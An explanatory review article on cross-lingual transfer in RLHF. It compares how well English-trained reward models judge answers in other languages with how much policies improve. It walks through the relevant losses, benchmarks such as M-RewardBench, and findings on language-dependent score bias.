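# Do reward models transfer to unseen languages when policies do not?

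## What do a reward model and a policy learn, and when is a language unseen?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that people like its answers better. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score that stands in for human judgement. Training changes the policy so that its answers earn higher scores. People use the resulting systems in many languages, but developers train and test reward models mostly in English (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, *M-REWARDBENCH*, 2024).

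Suppose a developer has a large set of English comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. The developer can train a reward model on this data to score answers, or train a policy on it directly to write better ones. The reward model may then pick the better of two Korean answers, and the policy may write better Korean than it did before, even though neither was trained on any Korean comparisons. Several studies find that reward models transfer well to new languages and that policies often gain less. Whether this contrast is real depends on what each model learned from the English data and how much of the new language the rest of its training data included.

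### The training sequence

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a pretrained model given a question about the capital of France continues with more questions about capitals. To address this, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Developers then collect comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, during optimisation, the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy.

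OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set this pattern, used about 10,000 supervised examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for optimisation. Lambert describes a larger open recipe from 2024, Tülu 3, with about a million supervised examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the latest recipes train several specialist models and then merge their skills into one. It is still easiest to see where language comes in with the older sequence, because each stage has its own data and the language can differ between stages.

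### What the reward model learns

Developers usually make a reward model out of the SFT model, so the scorer and the writer start from the same weights. They add a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For one comparison it is:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

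Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and r the score. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns the gap between the scores into the probability that a judge would prefer y⁺. If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training to reduce the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

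Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. This helps across languages, because a reward model that scored every Korean answer three points below its English equivalent could still rank Korean answers perfectly.

### What the policy learns

A policy has a bigger output to get right. Where the reward model returns one number for a whole answer, the policy must assign a probability to every possible next token, at every step. Optimisation raises its expected score while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

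maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

E is the average over prompts x and over the answers y that the policy writes to them. π is the policy, and π₀ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

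The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a Korean prompt has only two possible answers, which score 1.5 and 0.5, and the reference model writes the better one 20% of the time. With β at 0.5, the best policy writes the better answer 65% of the time, which raises the average score from 0.70 to 1.15 at a penalty of 0.24. With β at 1, it writes that answer only 40% of the time. However good the reward model is, an answer that the reference model almost never writes stays rare unless its score is very high.

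Rafailov and colleagues also prove that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. So the three-point handicap on Korean does no harm here either, provided it applies equally to every answer to a given prompt. But a reward model that scored English answers higher than Korean ones on the same Korean prompt would push the policy towards replying in English.

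Several algorithms can pursue this objective. The older standard, PPO, trains an additional model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the policy's expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced in work on mathematical reasoning, does not need this model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the policy more likely to write the right answer and less likely to write the wrong ones. GRPO has since spread widely in the training of reasoning models, as *Demystifying Group Relative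 Policy Optimization* (2026) notes.

Best-of-n is simpler. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change, so the gain disappears without the reward model, and the selection is limited to answers the policy already writes. This is useful for studying transfer because any improvement must come from the scoring.

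Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact form of the best policy and solved it for the reward, which gives β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

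π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the preferred answer, and the other terms follow the same pattern. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.5 the probability inside the logarithm is then two thirds and the loss is 0.41. The policy writes nothing during this training; it only shifts probability between answers that are already in the data.

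The same weights can be a policy in one study and a reward model in another, because a DPO policy can score responses with its implicit reward, β log(π/π₀). Gureja and colleagues test such policies as "implicit" reward models, alongside classifiers with a scoring layer and general language models prompted to act as judges.

### Four places where a language can be present or absent

A language can appear in the pretraining text, the supervised examples, the preference labels and the optimisation prompts. "Unseen" means something different at each.

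A language missing from pretraining is fully foreign to the model, because no later stage supplies nearly as much text. This is rare even in models that their developers describe as English-only. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six common English corpora and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. They then tested English models in more than 50 languages. For RoBERTa, whose training text was 0.78% non-English, performance correlated more strongly with the amount of training text in each language (a rank correlation of 0.67 for the larger version on a part-of-speech test) than with the language's similarity to English. They conclude that such transfer is not "zero-shot", meaning success without any examples. Their evidence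 is correlational, and they did not test the conclusion by retraining a model on purely English text, which they think may be close to impossible at this scale.

Studies of reward transfer do not try to exclude the target language from pretraining. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) proposed using a reward model from one language to improve a policy in another. They tested summarisation in six languages, all of them in the pretraining corpus of their base model, mT5, and they expect the method to work only because multilingual pretraining has prepared the reward model for those languages. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Qwen2.5, whose pretraining covered more than 30 languages, and Llama 3.2. They report that 8% of the Llama 3 series' 15 trillion pretraining tokens, or about 1.2 trillion,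 were multilingual. When Korean is described as new in such a study, this means that it was absent from the training data used after pretraining.

If a language is missing from the supervised stage, the model can process the language but has never trained on example answers in it. Wu and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by training each policy on examples in its own language, about 30,000 for Turkish summarisation, with an instruction that named the language. They also tried translated examples as a separate condition. In studies that start from an instruction-tuned model, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, the model's developer has already chosen the languages of the supervised examples.

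Preference labels are harder to get than supervised examples, which developers can often assemble from existing datasets. In principle, a person has to judge particular answers to produce each label. The chat data of Wu and colleagues had 22,076 English comparisons for training but only 2,627 Russian ones. When people say a reward model has not seen a language, they usually mean that its preference training did not include that language. Hong and colleagues trained their English reward models on a synthetic set of 86,000 comparisons and tested them in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. For contrast, they trained other reward models on machine translations of the same comparisons.

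Optimisation prompts need neither answers nor labels, so they are easy to collect or translate. Wu and colleagues reused the target-language inputs of their supervised examples and left out the reference outputs. When they trained a Spanish policy against an English reward model, Spanish was therefore present in the policy's pretraining data, supervised examples and optimisation prompts, and missing only from the preference labels. Hong and colleagues translated 10,000 prompts into each target language, had a Qwen2.5 model write four answers to each, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the policy on those pairs with DPO. The Korean policy's pairs were therefore all in Korean, even though the English reward model that chose them had been trained on English labels.

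In DPO on a fixed set of English comparisons, each comparison supplies both the prompt and the preference label, so neither includes any Korean. A policy trained this way has seen less Korean than one trained on Korean prompts with an English reward model, and any difference between them may come from the prompts.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

One claim is that a reward model can score answers in a language that was absent from its preference labels. Researchers can test this without training a policy by giving the reward model pairs of answers in the new language and counting how often the better answer gets the higher score; guessing gives 50%. They can also use the reward model for best-of-n or reinforcement learning on prompts in the new language and see whether the answers improve. If a policy writes better Spanish after training on Spanish prompts with an English reward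 model, the scoring has transferred. This result doesn't show whether training the policy on English prompts alone would have improved its Spanish.

The other claim is that a policy trained in one language improves in another without being trained on any prompts in that language. For this to happen, the change in the policy's weights has to carry over by itself. Both claims can be true of the same pair of languages, and evidence for the first is not evidence against the second.

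*DeepSeekMath* contains a case of the second. Its 776,000 supervised examples covered English and Chinese mathematics, but its reinforcement learning used only about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. On two Chinese benchmarks, it rose from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%, so the policy gained about as much in Chinese as in English. However, Chinese was unseen only at the last stage, since the supervised examples included Chinese school problems on 76 topics. Korean would have been a harder test, because it was in neither the supervised examples nor the reinforcement learning questions.

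## How well do reward models judge answers in languages they were not trained on?

Reward models trained on English comparisons usually rank answers in other languages much better than chance, but less accurately than in English. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, one small model picked the better answer 90% of the time in English, 79% in Spanish and 70% in Chinese. Some of that drop may come from the tests, which are mostly machine translations. Even when a reward model ranks answers correctly within each language, its scores may not be comparable across languages.

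### English labels against translated labels

In the cleanest test, Hong and colleagues trained one reward model on English comparisons and one on each machine translation of them, so that only the language differed. They trained each reward model twice, starting once from Llama 3.2 3B and once from Qwen2.5 3B. The comparisons came from a pool of five helpfulness and safety datasets. ArmoRM, an existing English reward model, had labeled more than half of that pool.

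The test used RewardBench, a standard English benchmark for reward models, translated into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. Its four categories are ordinary chat, chat with wrong answers that look good ("Chat-Hard"), safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. The table gives the average accuracy over the four categories, in per cent. "Matched" means that the reward model was trained on comparisons in the same language as the test.

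| Test language | Llama, matched | Llama, English-trained | Qwen, matched | Qwen, English-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 78.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 | 79.0 | 75.8 | 79.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 | 71.6 | 68.5 | 72.8 |
| Chinese | 65.6 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 72.2 |

The English-trained model scores higher than the matched model in all eight comparisons, but reasoning accounts for much of the lead. It leads by 26.7 points on Chinese reasoning with Llama and 16.9 with Qwen, and by about 12 points on Korean reasoning with either. It trails on ordinary Chinese chat, by 14.0 points with Llama and 11.1 with Qwen. The Llama version gets only 54.7% of the Chinese chat pairs right, barely better than guessing. Without the reasoning category, the English-trained models would trail the matched ones by two to three points in Chinese and lead by one to five points in the other three languages.

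The comparison also favors English, because the English-trained model learned from the original text and the others learned from machine translations of it. This could matter most for code and mathematics, where a small translation error can erase the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. The experiment therefore shows that training on English originals works better than training on machine translations of the same comparisons, but not that English labels work better than an equal number of labels that Korean speakers wrote for Korean answers.

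The results in the appendix are more informative about transfer because they give every reward model's accuracy in every language. Matching the training language to the test language hardly helped. With Llama, the Korean-trained model scored 67.3% in Korean, below the Spanish-trained model (70.7%) and the Italian-trained one (70.3%). The Chinese-trained model came last of the five on the Chinese test. The Korean-trained model scored 79.6% in English, 12 points higher than in Korean, the only language of its preference labels.

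If a reward model trained on Korean labels judges English better than Korean, the language of the labels is unlikely to explain most of the drop outside English. Much of the difference must then come from the base model's weaker grasp of Korean or from flaws in the translated test.

English also looks less special as a training language in a larger model. Hong and colleagues repeated the training with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In Italian, Korean and Chinese, the English-trained model scored about one point higher than the model trained on the language being tested, but in Spanish it scored lower, with 80.1% against 81.0%. The Spanish-trained model averaged 75.6% across Italian, Korean and Chinese, which neither model had in its preference data, and the English-trained model averaged 74.7%. On Chinese, the English-trained model scored lower than the Spanish-, Italian- and Korean-trained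 ones. Transfer is strong in all of these runs, but at this size it doesn't depend on training on English.

### Does English training disturb the model less?

Hong and colleagues call English a lingua franca for reward models. Their explanation is that a multilingual base model already represents many languages well, and training on English comparisons damages those representations less than training on other languages does.

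To measure the damage, they took passages from BeleBele, a reading test with the same texts in many languages. They fed the five versions of a passage to a model and kept the final internal vector for each one. Stacking the five vectors as rows gives a matrix, and the matrix has five singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, from largest to smallest. Each one measures how much of the matrix lies along one of five perpendicular directions. The test statistic is the share of the largest:

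f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

If the model represents all five versions with the same vector, f is 1. If the five vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, f is 0.2. In an intermediate case with two languages, vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have singular values of √1.8 and √0.2, or 1.34 and 0.45, so the largest is 0.75 of their sum. If training raises the similarity to 0.98, this share rises to 0.91. A rise in f therefore means that the model separates the languages less well.

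The English-trained reward models stayed closest to the original model on this measure. The Korean-trained ones tended to move furthest, towards a single shared direction. This collapse was stronger with Llama than with Qwen, and the matched models also trailed the English-trained one in accuracy by more with Llama.

Hong and colleagues also looked for evidence in the base models by comparing the lengths of the vectors that represent individual tokens. In OLMo-1B and SmolLM-1.7B, which were pretrained mainly on English, the distribution of lengths for English tokens clearly differed from those for the other languages, especially Korean and Chinese. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, the distributions were similar across languages. Hong and colleagues infer that these multilingual models learned all five languages well enough for their representations of them to be worth preserving.

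The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across a few models. It also doesn't fit the order of the results very well. The Korean-trained Llama model beat the Chinese-trained one on both the Korean and the Chinese test, even though Korean training tended to cause the most collapse. Machine-translated training text could also have both disturbed the representations and lowered the accuracy. A more direct test would be to train a reward model on Korean comparisons with a penalty against collapse. If the explanation is right, accuracy should recover.

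### From ranking to a better policy

A reward model that is right 70 or 80% of the time may still be good enough to train a policy. Hong and colleagues tested this with the policies they had trained with DPO on the answer pairs each reward model chose. Each policy, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, answered 805 test prompts in its own language, and GPT-4o compared its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

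With the English reward model, the win rate rose in all four languages, with the largest gain, 9.3 percentage points, in Spanish. The paper's introduction also gives an average increase of 9.5% over the four languages. The two figures can't both be in percentage points, because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. The 9.5% may be a relative increase, such as from 40% to 43.8%, but the paper doesn't explain it. The 9.3-point figure is safer to quote, as the largest gain rather than a typical one.

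Policies trained with the English reward model beat those trained with a matched reward model in three languages and tied with them in Chinese. The tie fits the English reward model's poor results on Chinese chat, since the test prompts are mostly chat. GPT-4o judged all the comparisons, so the result also depends on how well it judges Korean or Italian.

### A wider test in 23 languages

Four languages is a small sample, and all four have a large presence on the web. Gureja and colleagues built M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. They removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon", and items about code documentation that translated badly. This left 2,869 comparisons per language. They also added 800 comparisons between translations to or from German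 and Chinese that human translators had rated.

Machine translation can change which answer is better, so the team asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to choose between the answers in a sample. The speakers agreed with the dataset's labels 80 to 87% of the time before the team cleaned the data, and 94 to 98% afterwards. Most of the early disagreements were about safety items, where the refusal of a harmful request was labelled as better but the speaker preferred the answer that helped. The team discussed these cases with the speakers and updated the labels, so the later figures are not a fully independent check.

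All of the models that Gureja and colleagues tested did worse on average in the other languages than in English, but the gap depended on the type of model. General language models prompted to act as judges lost about 3 points on average. Reward models with a scoring layer and DPO policies used as implicit reward models both lost more than 8. The largest drops were more than 13 points.

Accuracy also varies widely between languages, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 Turbo, the best judge at the time, scored from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The best model with a scoring layer, URM (built on Llama 3.1 8B), ranged from 64.0% in Hebrew to 79.8% in Spanish. Another model of that type, Tülu 2.5 13B, scored 75.2% in Portuguese but 56.3% in Hindi, which is too low to be of much use.

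Chat was again the weak point. On ordinary chat, URM lost 20.8 points in languages other than English, and a DPO policy, Tülu 2 13B, lost 20.4. None of the seven prompted judges among the ten best models lost more than 2.8 points on chat. Reasoning held up best, with an average loss of 2.3 points across the same ten models. The Chinese chat result of Hong and colleagues therefore looks like one case of a broader weakness in models that output only a score. Their overall average gives reasoning a quarter of the weight, so it overstates transfer for a developer who mainly wants to improve conversation.

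Reward models tended to be more accurate in languages with more available data. Averaged over all models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Translation quality also mattered. Scores were 1 to 3 points lower on a second version of the benchmark, which Gureja and colleagues translated with NLLB, an open model rated below Google Translate in earlier studies. These two effects are difficult to separate because machine translation is usually worse in languages with less data. A low score in Arabic may come from the model's weakness in Arabic or from errors in the translation. Some of the gap between languages comes from the benchmark, but measuring how much would require a version that human translators wrote from scratch.

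### Newer judges owe most of their accuracy to the base model

Scores on M-RewardBench have risen a lot since 2024, when the best judge reached 83.5% and the best model with a scoring layer reached 76.2%. In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) tested newer judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Several were trained only on English judging data and still reach about 88% in the other languages. The table compares them with multilingual versions and with Qwen3-14B, a general model not specially trained as a judge.

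| Judge | Languages in its judge training | RewardBench (English) | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | none | 89.72 | 88.46 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | English | 91.00 | 88.07 |
| mR3-Qwen3-14B | 72 | 90.79 | 89.18 |
| RM-R1-32B | English | 90.89 | 87.98 |
| Nemotron-49B, English | English | 88.72 | 88.25 |
| Nemotron-49B, multilingual | 13 | 89.62 | 89.03 |

English-trained judges now score at most three points lower in other languages than in English. This small gap is weak evidence that judge training transfers, because Qwen3-14B already scored 88.46% in the other languages before it was trained to judge. R3, which adds training on about 4,000 English examples, gained 1.3 points in English and lost 0.4 in the other languages. The eight-billion-parameter R3 barely changed in English and lost 0.7 points in the other languages, while the four-billion-parameter version lost half a point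 in English and stayed level in the others.

Saying that a reward model transfers can mean two things. The first is that a judge trained on English works in Korean, which is clearly true of these models. The second is that training on English judgements made the model better at judging Korean. There is almost no sign of this for R3, because the base model already had nearly all of the ability. The experiments of Hong and colleagues can't show whether training helped, because they compare trained reward models with each other and don't report how well the base model judges when simply prompted.

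Training on many languages seems to add a point or two to the scores of judges as strong as mR3 and Nemotron. mR3 beat its base model on M-RewardBench by 0.7 points at 14 billion parameters, 1.9 at 8 billion and 3.1 at 4 billion. It also beat R3 at every size, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because mR3 trained on 100,000 examples and R3 on 4,000 or 14,000. The two Nemotron judges are more similar in design. The multilingual one scored 0.8 points higher on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval, a test in 18 languages, but 1.2 points lower on IndoPref, which uses prompts and human preferences collected in Indonesian.

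### How much of the 72 languages did mR3 see?

mR3 has the widest language coverage of any reward model that Anugraha and colleagues compare, and the way they chose its data affects what the coverage means. They began with more than three million examples in 125 languages, from six public datasets on human preferences, general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Where an example had no scoring rubric, GPT-4.1 wrote one. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example in three ways: with English instructions and English reasoning, with instructions in the example's own language and English reasoning, and with both in the example's own language.

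They kept an example only if the large model reached the right verdict all three ways. They also discarded examples that a smaller version of the same model solved in all five attempts, since training on these would add little. They selected 100,000 of the remaining 441,199 examples, favoring harder ones. The Qwen3 models were then trained to imitate the large model's reasoning and verdicts, starting with the easiest examples, which had worked best on a validation set.

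These filters favour languages that the large model already handles well. The eight languages with the most resources make up 61% of the final data, and another 18 make up 34%. The 21 languages with the fewest resources share 33 examples, so most have one or two. mR3 has effectively not been trained to judge in those languages, so anything it does well in them is transfer.

There is some evidence that reward models do transfer. INCLUDE is a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, some of them low-resource. On the low-resource languages, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 47.0% and mR3 of the same size scored 62.8% when they had to reason in the language of the question. When both reasoned in English, they scored 66.1% and 67.8%. Most of the 15.8-point gain therefore came from learning to reason in the language at all. In a Telugu example from Anugraha and colleagues,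 the model without mR3's training repeatedly wrote that it would think carefully about a sum but never began to work it out, while mR3 solved it.

Anugraha and colleagues also asked 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the reasoning of the 14-billion-parameter versions of mR3 and Qwen3, on a scale from 1 to 3, for factual correctness and for logic. Each speaker rated each model's reasoning on 15 questions. When both models reasoned in the speaker's language, mR3 averaged 2.78 for facts and 2.67 for logic, against 2.06 and 2.05 for Qwen3. The researchers report that the preference for mR3 extends to very low-resource languages it was not trained on.

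Results are more mixed for the three languages classed as low-resource. In Albanian, the rating for facts rose from 1.8 to 2.9 and the rating for logic from 2.0 to 2.8. In Javanese, both rose from 1.3 to 2.0, with every item rated exactly 2, but English reasoning did better at 2.7. In Telugu, facts stayed at 2.5 and logic fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Each speaker rated so few items that the Telugu change is probably noise, but neither score improved. The speakers also rated the quality of mR3's explanations, not whether it picks the better answer more often. For languages with almost no training data, there is therefore decent evidence that mR3 reasons better, but much less evidence that it ranks answers better.

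A judge that scores higher on a benchmark does not always produce a better policy. Anugraha and colleagues used mR3 to choose preference pairs in 69 languages and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them with DPO. On a test of difficult instructions in 23 languages, the model's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. Using the multilingual Nemotron judge instead, which scores slightly lower than mR3 on M-RewardBench, raised it to 47.0%. On knowledge and mathematics, mR3 produced the better policy. Gureja and colleagues had warned that they did not know whether a high score on their benchmark would lead to better policies, and these results don't settle the question.

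### Ranking within a language and comparing scores across languages

All of the accuracy figures so far come from pairs of answers in the same language. They don't show whether a score of 3 in Greek means the same as a score of 3 in English. Suppose a reward model scores a good and a bad answer to the same question in both languages:

| | English | Greek |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2 | 7 |
| Bad answer | −2 | 3 |

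The good answer scores 4 points higher than the bad one in each language. By the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives the good answer a 98% chance of being preferred in both English and Greek, and the model's ranking accuracy is perfect in both. But the bad Greek answer scores higher than the good English one, so the formula gives the good English answer only a 27% chance of being preferred over it. A filter that keeps every answer scoring above 0 would separate good answers from bad ones in English but keep all of them in Greek.

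Subtracting each language's average score (0 for English, 5 for Greek) fully corrects this example because the shift is the same for every Greek answer. This would not work if Greek raised only the bad answer's score. If the good answer scored 2 in Greek and the bad one scored 3, the ranking would be wrong, and subtracting the same number from every Greek score would not change the order.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that reward models and prompted judges tend to give higher scores in languages they know less well. The study used four reward models and four prompted judges to score the same answers from RewardBench and M-RewardBench in 23 languages, including English. The prompted judges averaged 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest average scores in Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi, and their lowest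 in English. Their scores tended to be lower in languages with a larger share of the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81.

Language has a large effect on which answers pass a filter. Zhou and colleagues set one threshold for each evaluator and task category, at the median score, and counted how many answers passed in each language. For the reward models, the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates across languages averaged 33 percentage points, and was 43 points on Chat-Hard. With the reward model Skywork-Llama, 23% of safety answers passed in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech, the worse answer accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English, below the threshold, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it, although the model ranked the better answer first in both languages. Two later judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern,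 with gaps of 14 to 33 points.

However, these scores are all for the rejected answer in each pair. Zhou and colleagues left out the preferred answers because those tended to bunch near the top of the scale. The scores in Greek or Hebrew may be high because the evaluators add something to every answer's score in those languages, as in the table above, or because they are worse at noticing what is wrong with a bad answer. Scoring the preferred answers as well would distinguish these explanations, since good answers would also score higher only under the first.

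The ranking results suggest that the second explanation is partly right. Zhou and colleagues argue that accuracy on pairs stays high and so doesn't reveal the bias, but in their own results it is often lower in lower-resource languages. On chat, Skywork-Llama ranked 99% of the English pairs correctly but only 74% of the Hebrew pairs, and URM's accuracy fell from 97% to 56%. The reward models' scores were also more spread out in English than in any other language, which would be expected if they distinguish good answers from bad ones more sharply in English.

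The translations in M-RewardBench add some further doubt. Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate and then filtered them, though Zhou and colleagues describe them as the work of professional human translators. The answers therefore don't mean quite the same thing in every language, and a translation could obscure the fault that made an answer worse.

Zhou and colleagues propose that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. They measured uncertainty by how improbable each answer was under the base model, summed over all its tokens. Languages with more improbable text did receive higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. If uncertainty were the whole cause, more improbable text should also score higher within a single language, but on chat it mostly scored lower. An effect of language also remained after they controlled for uncertainty, so uncertainty explains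 at most part of the bias.

Subtracting each language's average score reduced the reward models' gap in pass rates from 33 points to 12. The remaining gap came partly from differences in the spread of scores and partly from language effects that differed from item to item. These item-specific effects made up 19% of the remaining variation in scores and are the more serious problem for training, because an error that affects only one of two answers can reverse their ranking.

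The correction also has a practical weakness, because it requires knowing an answer's language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English. Skywork-Llama scores English lower, so the English threshold was also lower. Judged against that threshold, 75% of the mixed prompts passed, although each threshold was set to pass 50%.

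How much score differences between languages matter depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-n, the selection of answer pairs for DPO, and GRPO all compare answers to the same prompt. If those answers are all in Greek, a constant bonus for Greek cancels out. GRPO's scaling also evens out differences in the spread of scores between languages. In these cases, an English-trained reward model only needs to rank the answers well.

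The bonus matters when a developer pools answers from several languages and keeps the highest-scoring ones, because the selection will favour the languages the reward model scores generously. It could also push a policy towards replying in those languages. Zhou and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a policy to test it.

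## Can a reward model trained in one language improve a policy in another?

A reward model trained in one language can usually improve a policy in another. When an English-trained reward model scores a policy's Turkish answers, the policy tends to improve about as much as it would with a Turkish reward model. In nearly all of the experiments behind this finding, however, the policy also trained on prompts in the target language, so they are mostly evidence that the reward model's scoring transfers across languages, rather than the policy's training.

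### Thirty foreign pairings

Later work builds on a study by Wu and colleagues. Their summarisation data came from Seahorse, in which people had marked summaries as good or bad in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained a reward model on each language's ratings and used it on policies in all six languages. This gave six same-language pairings, such as a Turkish reward model with a Turkish policy, and 30 cross-language ones. Each policy had already learned to summarise from examples in its own language.

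They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries per document (best-of-n) and for reinforcement learning with PPO. A judge then had to choose between the result and a summary from the original policy, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2-L judged every pairing, and native or advanced speakers judged the English and Spanish summaries.

When PaLM-2-L judged the best-of-n outputs, the English reward model had a win rate of 56.4% in German, 63.1% in Vietnamese, 66.1% in Spanish, 67.2% in Turkish and 70.7% in Russian. It beat the native reward model by 4 to 7 points in all five languages. Reward models trained in other languages were less reliable. The Russian and Vietnamese ones made German and English summaries slightly worse, with win rates between 46.5% and 48.2%.

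Of the 30 foreign pairings, 17 beat the native one. The table gives average win rates (%), calculated from the results for each pairing. In both columns, each language counts equally as a source and as a target, so the strength of English as a source doesn't bias the comparison.

| Method and judge | Native reward model | Foreign reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, PaLM-2-L | 58.7 | 58.8 |
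| Best-of-64, GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| PPO, GPT-4 | 59.0 | 58.4 |

A foreign reward model was about as useful as a native one on average, but the results for single pairings are much less stable. The Vietnamese reward model was among the worst sources for best-of-n, with a win rate of 46.5% in German, but it reached 63.9% in German with PPO. PPO hardly changed the Russian policy. Its KL divergence from the original policy never exceeded 0.15, while the Vietnamese policy's reached 4.37, and its win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were between 50.0% and 52.5%. Wu and colleagues did not tune PPO separately for each pairing, so a weak result with PPO may come from the training settings.

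Human judgements confirm that foreign reward models help with summaries. With PPO, people preferred the new Spanish summaries 65.9% of the time when the reward model was English and 62.7% when it was Spanish. For the new English summaries, the figures were 66.2% with the Vietnamese reward model and 61.4% with the English one. Each figure comes from 250 comparisons and has a margin of error of about six points, which is too wide to tell whether native or foreign reward models are better.

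The evidence from dialogue is weaker. Wu and colleagues used OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with human preferences, in English, Spanish and Russian. PPO barely worked on this data even with a native reward model, as the dataset's creators had also found, so the useful results come from best-of-n. When the Spanish reward model picked English answers, people preferred them 71.4% of the time, the highest human win rate in the study. When the English reward model picked Spanish answers, the case that matters more to a developer who has only English labels, people preferred them just 52.0% of the time. That figure was 58.0% with GPT-4 as the judge and 65.0% with PaLM-2-L. There were only 100 human comparisons, so 52.0% is compatible with either a real gain or no gain.

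### Translating the ratings or the examples

A developer with English ratings could also translate them into Turkish and train a Turkish reward model. Wu and colleagues used Google Translate to test this for all 30 pairings. Under best-of-n, the reward models trained on translated ratings averaged a win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for direct transfer.

About three quarters of direct transfer's small lead over translation comes from the English ratings. Used directly, the English reward model averaged 64.7% over the other five languages, while its translated versions averaged 58.7%. For the remaining five source languages, the average gap was less than half a percentage point, and the Russian ratings worked better after translation. The results support using an English reward model directly, which also takes less work because one model covers every target language, but they don't show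 that direct transfer is better in general.

In mathematics, too, reward models trained only on English did about as well in other languages as reward models trained on those languages. In *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that score each step of a solution, using English data and its translations into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. Each reward model picked among 64 solutions to each problem from MATH500, a standard test. Over the six languages other than English, average accuracy was 42.1% with the English-only reward model and 41.4% with the same-language one for the first policy, 42.7% and 42.4% for the second, and 53.7% and 53.8% for the third. Training one reward model on all seven languages added at most a percentage point to the English-only results.

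The English-only reward model also helped in Bengali, Japanese, Telugu and Thai, which were absent from all of the reward training. For one policy, average accuracy rose from 18.2% with a single answer to 32.9% with the reward model's scoring. Taking the most common answer, which needs no reward model, reached 24.7%, so the scoring accounted for much of the improvement.

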